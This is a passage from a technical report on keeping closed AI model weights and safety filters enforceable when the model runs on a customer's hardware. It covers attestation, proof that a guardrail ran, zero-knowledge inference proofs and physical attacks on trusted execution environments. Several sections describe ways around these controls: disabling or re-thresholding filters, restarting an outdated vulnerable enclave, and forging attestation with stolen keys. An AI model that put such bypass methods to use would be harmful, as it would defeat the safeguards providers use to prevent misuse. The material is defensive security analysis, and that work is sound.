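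The documentation lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from the smaller, faster line of the Gemini family. In April 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of newer Flash models on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Open-weight models have probably matched a 2025 Flash model by now, so this deployment is evidence that the method works commercially, but not that it would withstand a determined attempt to gain access to a rare and dangerous ability.

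The air-gapped version can't use a heartbeat. Cirrascale is a cloud provider that sells Gemini in both forms. In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, its chief executive, Dave Driggers, says that the server holds the full model, that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, and that the deployment is "completely outside of Google". The article also reports that the model vanishes when someone unplugs the server. This fits how TEEs work, since they hold decrypted data only in working memory and destroy their keys at shutdown. But the server must be able to unlock the model again after a restart, and on an air-gapped machine this can't depend on a live decision by Google.

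Google also relies on contracts. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed in April 2026, offer Gemini only as a service that Google operates. Customers may not download any part of the model, reverse-engineer it, or use its output to build a similar one. They must restrict who can reach Google's models, keep the hardware in secured rooms, and report any breach promptly. Google may suspend a customer that breaks these security rules. It isn't clear how Google would operate, or suspend, a machine as far outside its reach as Driggers describes.

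### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

Attestation can also protect the customer from the provider. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, this version runs on infrastructure that Cohere manages, so the customer never has the weights, even in encrypted form.

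The check runs in the opposite direction from Google's. The customer's software verifies the TEE before it sends anything and refuses to connect if the measurement is wrong. It then encrypts each prompt with a key that the TEE generated. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither the cloud company nor Cohere's own staff can read the prompts or the answers.

Customers still have to trust whoever checks the evidence. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, on Intel processors an Intel service checks the evidence and vouches for the machine, while on AMD processors a Cohere program on the customer's side checks it directly. Cohere told Kerner (*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026) that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only at startup. Cohere plans to publish the full serving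 software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data.

This privacy removes most of Cohere's ways of detecting misuse. Cohere can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they use, and it can shut the deployment down. Under its zero-retention option, it keeps no prompts or answers, so it would have no record to check if it suspected a customer. A content filter would have to run inside the TEE, and Cohere's security documentation doesn't describe one.

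### The safeguards each deployment keeps

The public documents are much more specific about secrecy than about misuse:

| | Gemini, connected | Gemini, air-gapped | Cohere's encrypted vault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Customer's premises | Customer's premises or a partner's | Infrastructure managed by Cohere |
| Keeping the weights from the customer | Confidential virtual machines | Confidential computing in Cirrascale's version, plus a contractual ban on downloads | Customer never receives them |
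| Cutting off access | Automatic after 30 minutes without a heartbeat | Contractual right to suspend or terminate | Operator can stop the service |
| Content filter | None described | Terms allow for safety filters, which some customers may be able to turn off | None described |
| Usage records | On-site gateway, for the customer's audits | On-site gateway, for the customer's audits | Timing and size of requests |

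Google may well run filters that its public documents don't mention, but a filter can't safeguard against a customer who is allowed to turn it off. Under the air-gapped terms, customers are solely responsible for what the model produces if they disable or modify a safety filter, where the service permits this.

If the hardware works as intended, the customer can't alter the weights, so refusal training should hold up as well as it does on a hosted model. This is the clearest gain, though none of the companies advertises it. SOLID and disguised weights on an unchecked GPU don't offer this protection, and a provider using attestation would lose it too by letting customers fine-tune the model without checking what they trained it to do.

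Controls on individual users are weaker. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the customer in its reference design decides who may use the model, which prompts go in, and how long to keep the logs. The provider can withhold the key from the whole organisation but can't close one employee's account, and it may never learn that an employee misused the model.

Distillation is also harder to detect when all the traffic stays in the customer's building, because the provider can't see the account and traffic patterns that Anthropic used to detect distillers. Google's terms prohibit distillation, but a customer could collect answers continuously, restricted only by the server's speed and any limits that the software in the TEE imposes.

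### The cost in speed

Keeping a model secret used to make it run much more slowly. The fiftyfold slowdown that Zhang and colleagues reported for older TEEs arose mainly because the TEE covered only the processor and not the GPU.

On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, confidential computing can add almost no performance overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection, and changes nothing else. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure, but the comparison is well controlled and they also report unfavorable results.

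| Workload | Slowdown with protection |
| --- | --- |
| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, mostly generating text | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| One GPU, standard software in an unsuitable mode | 35–39% |

The four- and eight-GPU tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights. A 3% slowdown on eight GPUs equals the loss of about a quarter of one GPU, which is small compared with the network delays of split inference.

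The large slowdowns occur because encrypting the channel between the processor and the GPU adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the processor sends. In a test that imitated a small language model, generating one step of output took 181 instructions, and protection made it take 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled all the instructions into a single submission, the slowdown fell to 4%. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay that better software can't remove entirely.

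Asad and Grunseid cite a study that found the same delay on the command channel of the H100, NVIDIA's previous-generation GPU. Because the delay predates Blackwell, much of the recent improvement may come from software that avoids it.

A customer's overhead will depend on how it uses the model. Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead can also be 30–40% for long prompts with short answers, so a company that uses the model to sort documents might see much more overhead than one that uses it to write reports. They didn't measure the time that attestation and startup take, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

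### What a measurement can't show

Approved software can still be unsafe, because a measurement shows only that the TEE has loaded one exact version of a program. Siddique writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's article that an approved application that includes an export function still has that function after attestation. Similarly, a safety filter that misses half of all dangerous requests can have a valid measurement.

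Somebody therefore has to review the code before anyone approves its measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving all parties access to the source code, then checking that the running program was built from it. The best method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then build the program, calculate its measurement and compare it with the approved one. If only the provider builds it, the customer can't rule out a hidden function that reveals prompts, and if only the company running the hardware does, the provider can't be sure the program won't leak the weights.

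The review has to cover the operating system, language interpreter and many software libraries in the approved image as well as the provider's own code, because a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing everything the loader doesn't need. They also warn about debug mode, which lets an outsider inspect a running TEE. If the key service releases the key to a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside the TEE as well.

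NVIDIA's reference design has similar limits. It should stop administrators from reading the model's memory or copying unencrypted weights from storage, but it doesn't protect against vulnerable software inside the TEE, a dishonest administrator of the key service, side channels or physical attacks. Physical attacks are a serious concern when the customer owns the building.

### Updates, revocation and offline machines

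If a hosted provider discovers a way around its filter, it can install a better filter for all users the same day. When the model runs on a customer's machine, someone has to deliver the update to that machine. If the filter is part of the approved software, updating it also changes the measurement, so the provider has to approve the new version and withdraw approval from the old one.

Leaving an old version of the loader on the key service's list of accepted versions is dangerous. Suppose that version 1 has a flaw that lets an attacker read the loader's memory, and version 2 fixes it. If the key service still accepts version 1, a customer can restart that version, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" (an enclave is a TEE). A provider that controls an online key service can simply remove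 version 1 from the list. If the key service is on an air-gapped site, the provider has to wait until somebody updates the list there.

Revocation is slow for the same reason. If a TEE renews its authorisation every T hours, a customer the provider cuts off can keep using the model for up to T hours, or T/2 on average if the cutoff comes at a random moment. With a 30-minute interval, this delay hardly matters. An offline customer might need an authorisation that lasts 30 days, about a third of the 93-day lag between closed and open-weight models that Raschka measured on 3 December 2026. If the software never has to renew its authorisation, the provider can't revoke it remotely.

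Contracts tend to give customers more time to install an update than someone needs to misuse a model. Google's air-gapped terms give customers who operate the software themselves 30 days from notice to install each new release. This deadline doesn't apply to Gemini, which Google says it operates itself, but it shows what Google considers practical for sites without a connection.

The customer also keeps the encrypted file after revocation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can store encrypted weights until somebody steals the key or finds a way to break the encryption. They recommend not using one key for too many copies, so that a stolen key opens only a few. This protects model weights less than it would protect personal data, because every copy contains the same model and an attacker needs to decrypt only one.

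### The customer's objection

The customer controls the data, but the provider still controls the model. This is a disadvantage for the customer, although Cirrascale advertises that customers no longer have to choose between the best models and models they can control.

The most obvious problem is reliability, because the customer can lose the model for reasons that wouldn't affect a customer with open weights. A factory that uses connected Gemini to predict equipment failures would lose access after half an hour without internet, even though the server still worked. The same would happen if the provider ended the contract, raised the price beyond what the factory could afford, or had to obey a government order.

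The customer also has to run the provider's software next to its most sensitive data, in an environment designed to keep the customer's own administrators out. NVIDIA lists a malicious program from the model provider among the threats that its design doesn't prevent. The customer can block the program's network access, but renewing an authorisation requires a connection. Restricting that connection to attestation messages would reduce the risk, and if the provider published the software, the customer could check what it does with the data.

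National security customers may object to the control itself. On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

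The two sides can negotiate some of this conflict by agreeing on a longer renewal interval, a notice period before any shutdown, or an independent custodian. Because the Weight Custody Manifest requires the custodian's signature as well as the builder's, an independent custodian could refuse to sign new conditions that the customer hadn't accepted. Each concession makes the model more dependable for the customer but slows the provider's response to misuse.

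Providers that insist on the strictest terms risk losing customers to alternatives. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after Anthropic changed its data-retention policy, and that Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models. Customers without their own models can switch to open-weight ones.

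## Proving that a safety filter ran

A provider whose model runs on a customer's machine needs to know that the customer hasn't switched off the safety filter. Remote attestation can help if the filter runs inside the TEE with the model, because the measurement then covers the filter's code too. Each answer can come with a signed statement that the filter processed it.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working system of this kind for online AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. Someone who chats with an agent on Telegram can't tell whether its developer really runs the advertised filter, and the developer may not want to publish the agent to prove it. The system works in five steps:

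1. The developer takes an open-source filter, or guardrail, and puts it in a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and hashes it. This measurement, m, covers the filter and its configuration.
3. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, which therefore stays secret.
4. For a request x, the wrapper produces a filtered response r, and the TEE signs a statement containing m and Hash(x, r).
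5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the published source code, hashes their own copy of the request and response, and checks both values and the signature.

The researchers tested the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. They changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check caught every change.

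The delay was measured with two filters. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | With the TEE | Without it | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the response (safety test) | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the response (fact-checking test) | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
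| Signing the statement | 98 ms | – | – |
| User's check | 5 ms | – | – |

The average increase, including signing, was 34%. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. The difference is mainly because the filter's entire software environment has to fit in the TEE's memory. It would matter less to a provider of large models, whose servers need far more memory anyway.

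The wrapper called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard as services outside the TEE. The signed statement showed that the wrapper had called the filter, but the user had to trust the service that returned the verdict. A provider could avoid relying on an outside service by running the filter's model inside the TEE.

### What the proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the filter is open source, a dishonest developer can also study it for ways past it. The unmeasured agent might also bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the TEE. The researchers suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, at that stage.

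Their Telegram demonstration also left the request out of the hash. A user could confirm that the filter had passed the response, but not which question the response answered. This matters for misuse because, as Anthropic's testers found, a harmful answer can look harmless when read without its question.

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", meaning it shows which code is running but not whether that code is safe. They studied routers, the services that forward requests to several AI companies. An ordinary router can read and change everything that passes through it. They describe AEGIS, a router that handles the text in 851 lines of code inside a TEE and adds about 6 ms per request. AEGIS users first audit the source code, or have a coding agent do it, and then build it themselves to learn what measurement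 to expect. When the researchers planted ten flaws in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

A router is much easier to audit than a filter. AEGIS should output the same bytes it receives, and an auditor can check this by reading a short program. A filter's behaviour depends mostly on its classifier's weights, and reading those doesn't reveal which dangerous requests it will miss, so the provider has to test the exact version it approves. Similarly, Bicakci (2026) argues in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation can establish which model and scoring rules were used to assess an application, but not whether the score was fair.

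The measurement also has to cover the filter's settings, because raising the alarm threshold high enough disables the filter without changing its code. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up options can change what approved software does. *KNOX* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, addresses a related risk by signing hashes of the agent's policy and of the request and regulations behind it, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

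### When the verified party owns the machine

Proof-of-Guardrail lets users check a developer's agent, and users who want a safe agent can ignore any answer that arrives without proof. A provider that ships a model would instead have to check its users. Someone seeking help with an attack doesn't care whether the answer comes with proof, so the provider has to check the filter before the model runs, because later evidence might expose misuse but can't prevent it. In AEGIS, the client also waits until the TEE has passed the check before sending any text, in this case to protect privacy.

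Control of the hardware also differs. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, and the developer only rents the machine. When users own the machine, no neutral company controls access to the TEE. The provider has to rely on the chip makers, and on the chips resisting tampering by someone who can open the server.

Some companies already accept this arrangement for commercial work. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a platform that runs customers' virtual machines on hardware belonging to anonymous owners. Targon releases the key to an encrypted virtual machine only after the machine passes attestation.

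*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models. Commercial technology already supports fifteen of them, but Ansari finds that these are ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. None is adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

Owning the machine also lets users probe the filter in private for as long as they like. On a hosted service, the provider could notice repeated attempts and close the account.

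One advantage of the reversal is that the filter needn't be public. Users of Proof-of-Guardrail need the source code to work out the expected measurement, but a provider that wrote the filter already knows the measurement. Bicakci recommends keeping scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write proposals to suit them, and the same reasoning applies to a filter. Customers would still want evidence that the filter isn't copying their documents. As a compromise, the provider could publish the filter's code and encrypt only its classifier's weights.

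### Checking content without revealing it

Gloria Z, who wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that companies can prevent misuse without collecting people's conversations by requiring every request to pass through approved software in a TEE. The filter reads the text inside the TEE, and the provider or an outside auditor receives only evidence that the approved software is running. If the filter flags a request, a second private system can decide what to do.

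Companies may fund much of the necessary engineering to meet commercial demand. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already built AI services on TEEs to convince customers that their text stays private. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference too (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

Without seeing the flagged text, the provider can't distinguish false alarms from real threats or learn from new kinds of attack, so it loses some ability to improve the filter. The provider could have the TEE send flagged exchanges to human reviewers. If the filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's hosted system does, one exchange in 2,000 would leave the TEE.

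Gloria Z's more serious concern is that a machine can run a second virtual machine outside the approved software, with no filter, and the first one's attestation won't reveal it. Auditors enforcing a treaty on AI would therefore have to account for every chip. Gloria Z roughly estimates that hiding 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre would provide enough computing for a prohibited training run in about 100 days. A provider with a closed model has an easier task, since a second virtual machine is useless to the customer unless it can also get the model's key.

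### Binding the filter to the model key

If the key broker checks only the program that loads the model, and the filter runs separately, the customer can stop the filter and keep using the model. The filter then enforces nothing, even if its own attestation was valid. The provider can prevent this by measuring everything together. In simplified form, the broker releases the model key only if

Hash(loader, filter, settings) = m*,

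where m* is the approved measurement. If the customer removes the filter or changes a setting, the broker withholds the key.

Several designs provide parts of this binding:

- *C8s* (2026), a system for managing confidential workloads, gives each secret its own release policy and ties it to the measurement of a particular workload, not to the machine. It lists model weights among the things a provider could protect this way.
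- *Tessera* (2026) applies the idea to small devices with AI accelerators. The developer encrypts the model's key together with a hash of the approved application, using a public key that belongs to one device. If the application includes the filter, an altered filter no longer matches the hash.
- *Governable AI* (2025) puts an AI system's rules in a separate enforcement module. Changing a single byte of the module makes its signature check fail, and the platform refuses to run it. The design assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically.

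Measuring the filter doesn't guarantee that it runs. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who compromises the operating system after start-up could swap program files or change the configuration. The filter also has to be on the only path to the model. In Proof-of-Guardrail, a proxy inside the TEE applies the filter and is the agent's only connection to a model. A provider would need the same arrangement, and the model would have to stop if the filter crashed. No published test seems to have combined a content filter with the key to a closed language model on a customer's own machine.

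In a split model, access to the server's layers could replace the key. The server would accept activations only from a client-side TEE that had run the approved filter on the prompt. That TEE would also have to run the model's first layers, because otherwise the client could run the filter on one prompt and send the server activations from another. The provider could then enforce an input filter without receiving the prompt as text, although the activations could still reveal it.

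### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Attestation relies on trusted hardware, but a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip for that assurance. The party running the model first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then runs the model in whole-number arithmetic, because floating-point results can vary between machines, and expresses every step as equations. The verifier tests these equations at random points, much as SLIP checks a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that they produced the answer.

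For models of a useful size, two systems released in late 2026 can prove that a safety filter ran. Anthropic built one of them, FlashProve, with academic and industry collaborators. Pogorelec (2026) reports its costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg (2026) describes the other system in *Sable*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
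| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 s) |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 17–21 s | About 19 s |
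| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost ratios aren't directly comparable because each project used a different baseline. Sable's 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens is about $16 per million tokens, on top of the cost of running the model. FlashProve gets its speed by proving 24 requests at once, and at that rate a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, while Sable checks every token of the reply and whether the reply ended where it should. But Sable is suitable only for open-weight models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights.

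In April 2026, Bicakci considered such proofs computationally impractical for models with tens of billions of weights. They are now possible, but still add far more computational overhead than confidential computing, which slowed text generation by about 3% on eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

A proof that the model ran doesn't show that a safety filter ran. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing systems prove only the transformer's computation, not the rest of the process. A filter that is also a transformer could have its own proof, but the provider would also need proof that the surrounding software acted on the filter's result.

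Zero-knowledge proofs can't keep the weights from a customer either, because they hide the weights only from the person checking the proof, and whoever produces it needs them. That is enough in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), where the goal is to let users confirm that a hosted service ran the model it promised. But a customer who produced the proofs at home would have the whole model and could run it without the filter.

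If inference were split between client and server, the provider would still hold some of the weights. The client could in principle prove that a public filter had approved its prompt and that the activations it sent came from the same prompt, without revealing the text in the proof. FlashProve and Sable weren't designed for this. They also take at least 17 seconds to check a proof, which might be tolerable once per prompt but not for every token of an answer.

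## Attacks by the owner of the hardware

A signed statement that a filter ran, or that a machine loaded approved software, is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. People with physical access to the chip usually have no reason to tamper with it in a cloud company's data centre, but on a customer's premises they may be the people the provider wants to restrain.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors when the attacker has physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks.

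### The attacker that confidential computing assumes

Engineers developed confidential computing mainly to protect tenants, companies that rent virtual machines on someone else's server. Tenants worry that an administrator, an intruder or the hypervisor (the software that manages the virtual machines) could read their data. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual assumption that the attacker controls all the system software, from the bootloader to the hypervisor, but doesn't attack the hardware.

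According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's confidential virtual machines, the design therefore treats the cloud company as untrusted as operator of the hypervisor but trusted as host of the running machine. Even the host's technicians count as untrusted while the hardware is switched off, but the design does not protect against someone who tampers with a machine while it runs.

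Trusting the host makes sense in the cloud, partly because someone has to be in the building to tamper with hardware, while a software intruder can be anywhere. Rezabek and colleagues also argue that a cloud company caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

In a local deployment, the customer is the host and the model's provider is the tenant. The customer has the machine, plenty of time and possibly a strong motive. An attack that leaves no trace outside the building doesn't put the customer's reputation at risk.

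According to *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.), the industry's stated goal is to make attacking a running platform not worthwhile, even for its owner. The industry is far from meeting this goal for the largest models. A customer who has spent $200,000 on GPUs won't be put off by spending another $1,000 to get a copy of a model that cost far more to train. The remaining deterrents are the skill required and the legal risk.

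### The published attacks

The attacks affect three technologies. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Access required | Products affected | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Secrets read, including attestation keys |
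| Battering RAM | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrets read, protected data open to tampering |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory | Secrets read, and attestation forged on Intel processors |

eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* points out that many blockchain, cloud and financial services depend on SGX. TEE.fail matters more for new deployments because it extends to recent servers. The stolen keys can also help an attacker compromise confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek, so moving the model onto a protected GPU doesn't avoid the problem.

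A software-only attack published in 2026 extracted the root attestation secret from one generation of AMD processors, which was enough to forge attestation reports from the affected chips.

The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because the provider would have few signs to detect if a customer attacked a machine in a private server room.

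### What the chip makers exclude and what they have changed

TEEs encrypt the machine's main memory, but current server processors turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value every time. In a technical paper, Intel (2026) warns that this keeps data confidential only from physical attackers who see the encrypted memory once, and not from those who can watch it change. The paper compares the protection against software and physical attackers:

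| Protection | Against software | Against physical attackers, standard mode | Against physical attackers, with added integrity checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back in place of new | Yes | No | No |

Programs can make their data harder to recognise by adding fresh random values each time they write to memory, but Intel notes that this takes extra storage. The Hacker News also expects software countermeasures to be expensive.

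A proper fix requires a different encryption engine inside the processor. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier SGX for consumer devices resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a new hardware fix.

Intel said in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research didn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans to provide mitigations, and took the same position on a related attack in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. After Battering RAM, Intel advised customers to protect their devices physically, SecurityWeek reported. This is sensible advice for a cloud company, but it can't help a provider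 whose customer is the threat. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

AMD has nevertheless narrowed the exclusion a little. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, it added a startup check for one kind of memory manipulation, according to Asad and colleagues. The attestation report shows whether the check was completed. In December 2025, AMD also released firmware updates against a different attack that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra layer of defence against something outside the company's threat model.

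These changes don't solve the larger problem. A check at startup can't rule out tampering later. Another recent AMD feature, ciphertext hiding, prevents the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory. TEE.fail still extracted secret keys with this feature switched on, because the feature restricts software and the attack relied on access to the hardware.

Some security specialists think the exclusion of physical attacks defeats the purpose of the technology. An Ars Technica article reposted by Wombatech (2025) quotes one who was surprised that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". The article also reports that more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances about what their TEEs protected. The chip makers' documents are clear about the limit, but a provider that reads only the marketing could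 easily miss it.

### What a stolen attestation key does to the design

The key broker releases the model key on the strength of a signed report, assuming that only a genuine TEE can produce the signature. Once someone outside the TEE has the attestation key, the broker's checks no longer distinguish a genuine machine from an impostor:

| The broker's check | What it normally establishes | After the attestation key is stolen |
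| --- | --- | --- |
| The signature matches the manufacturer's certificate | A genuine TEE made the report | Passes, because the key is genuine |
| The challenge is new | The report is recent | Passes, because the thief can sign new reports |
| The measurement is on the approved list | The machine runs approved software | Passes, because the thief chooses the measurement |
| The public key is in the signed report | Only the approved software can decrypt the model key | Passes, although the thief can decrypt it |

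The broker then sends the model key to someone who can decrypt the weights outside any TEE. The broker's software is working correctly, and a stricter list of approved measurements wouldn't have prevented this.

Tying the filter to the model key fails in the same way, because a forged report can contain the approved measurement while the machine runs something else. The signed statements in Proof-of-Guardrail would also no longer be reliable evidence that the guardrail ran. A forged report can misstate the firmware version too, so the broker can't be sure it is excluding machines without the latest updates.

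A customer may not need to forge an attestation, because the broker may have correctly released the key to a genuine TEE on the customer's own server. A physical attack on that server could expose the key and the weights. Forgery is harder on AMD's chips because AMD keeps its attestation keys in a separate security processor, whereas Intel's pass through main memory. But this doesn't protect secrets in the virtual machine's memory.

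After discovering a theft, the chip maker can revoke the key's certificate so that brokers reject it. Sakurai warns that this may take time, because someone must first report the problem to the chip maker. Revocation also can't recover weights that have already left the TEE. Google's 30-minute heartbeat and the renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest have the same limitation, because they stop only software that still obeys them.

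Once a single copy of the weights is released, the provider loses control of the model as permanently as if it had published them itself, although the additional danger shrinks as open-weight models reach the same abilities.

Each additional site also increases the risk. If each of n sites independently has a probability p of leaking the weights in a year, the probability of at least one leak is

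1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% risk per site, this is about 10% for ten sites and 63% for a hundred.

### Proving where a machine is

Standard attestation identifies the software and the chip but not which building the machine is in. Someone could therefore claim that a service is cloud-hosted while running it on a machine at home, where they can tamper with it. Several proposals add a second piece of evidence from the organisation that houses the machine.

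Rezabek and colleagues call their version Data Center Execution Assurance. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what software a machine started and signs the record. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The data-centre operator issues certificates for the TPMs in its servers.
2. As a confidential virtual machine starts, the TEE and the TPM each record hashes of its software.
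3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge and receives a signed report from each.
4. The verifier checks that the TPM belongs to the data centre and that the two records match.

The match is meant to stop someone from combining a TEE report from one machine with a TPM report from another. When a tenant rents a whole server and controls its software, the method adds a stronger link. The TPM makes a signing key available only if the server started the expected software, and the TEE includes a hash of that key in its own report.

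Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google's cloud with Intel processors and proved that it resists relayed reports, assuming among other things that the data-centre operator doesn't tamper with its hardware. The method doesn't yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which doesn't record enough about running software.

TEE Anchor does not use the TPM. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the chip maker's evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate. A report forged with a key stolen from another machine fails this check because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other machine's processor.

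In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TEEs. TPM reports alone take about 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites from Rezabek and colleagues. TEE Anchor also supports AMD and Arm designs, though Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available. The organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for the chip maker.

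Intel is developing a similar system for its own processors. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. They stress that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, who may be the owner or a company acting for the owner, but not Intel.

The Intel format has no built-in way to revoke one machine's statement, so the expiry date matters. Intel's tool sets statements to expire after five years by default, which is far too long for a provider protecting a lead of a few months. Bronk and colleagues recommend keeping the period short and doing a factory reset when a machine changes hands. The reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes its old statements useless.

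A simple version is already in use. According to Flashbots, Google publishes a registry in which anyone can look up an Intel processor's identifier to check whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots is a blockchain research company where most of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers work. Meta told Ars Technica that its protections would stop someone using TEE.fail from impersonating WhatsApp's servers, but didn't dispute that the attack could still extract secrets from the AMD hardware.

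### When the customer controls the site

Location checks keep impostor machines out, but a customer with a legitimate local deployment has physical access to the genuine server. The customer keeps that access even if the provider records the identifier of the server it delivers and every later report correctly shows that the model is running on it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsed organisation's own machines, including those who get it through mismanagement or by tampering before delivery.

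A useful endorsement therefore has to come from someone who controls access to the machine and has no interest in helping the customer extract the model:

| Where the machine is | Who could tamper with it | Value of an endorsement from the site's operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud company's data centre | The cloud company's staff | High, if the provider trusts the company's security |
| Independent partner's data centre | The partner's staff | Depends on the partner's security and its independence from the customer |
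| Customer's server room | The customer's staff | Low, unless an independent party controls access |
| Home computer or phone | The user | None |

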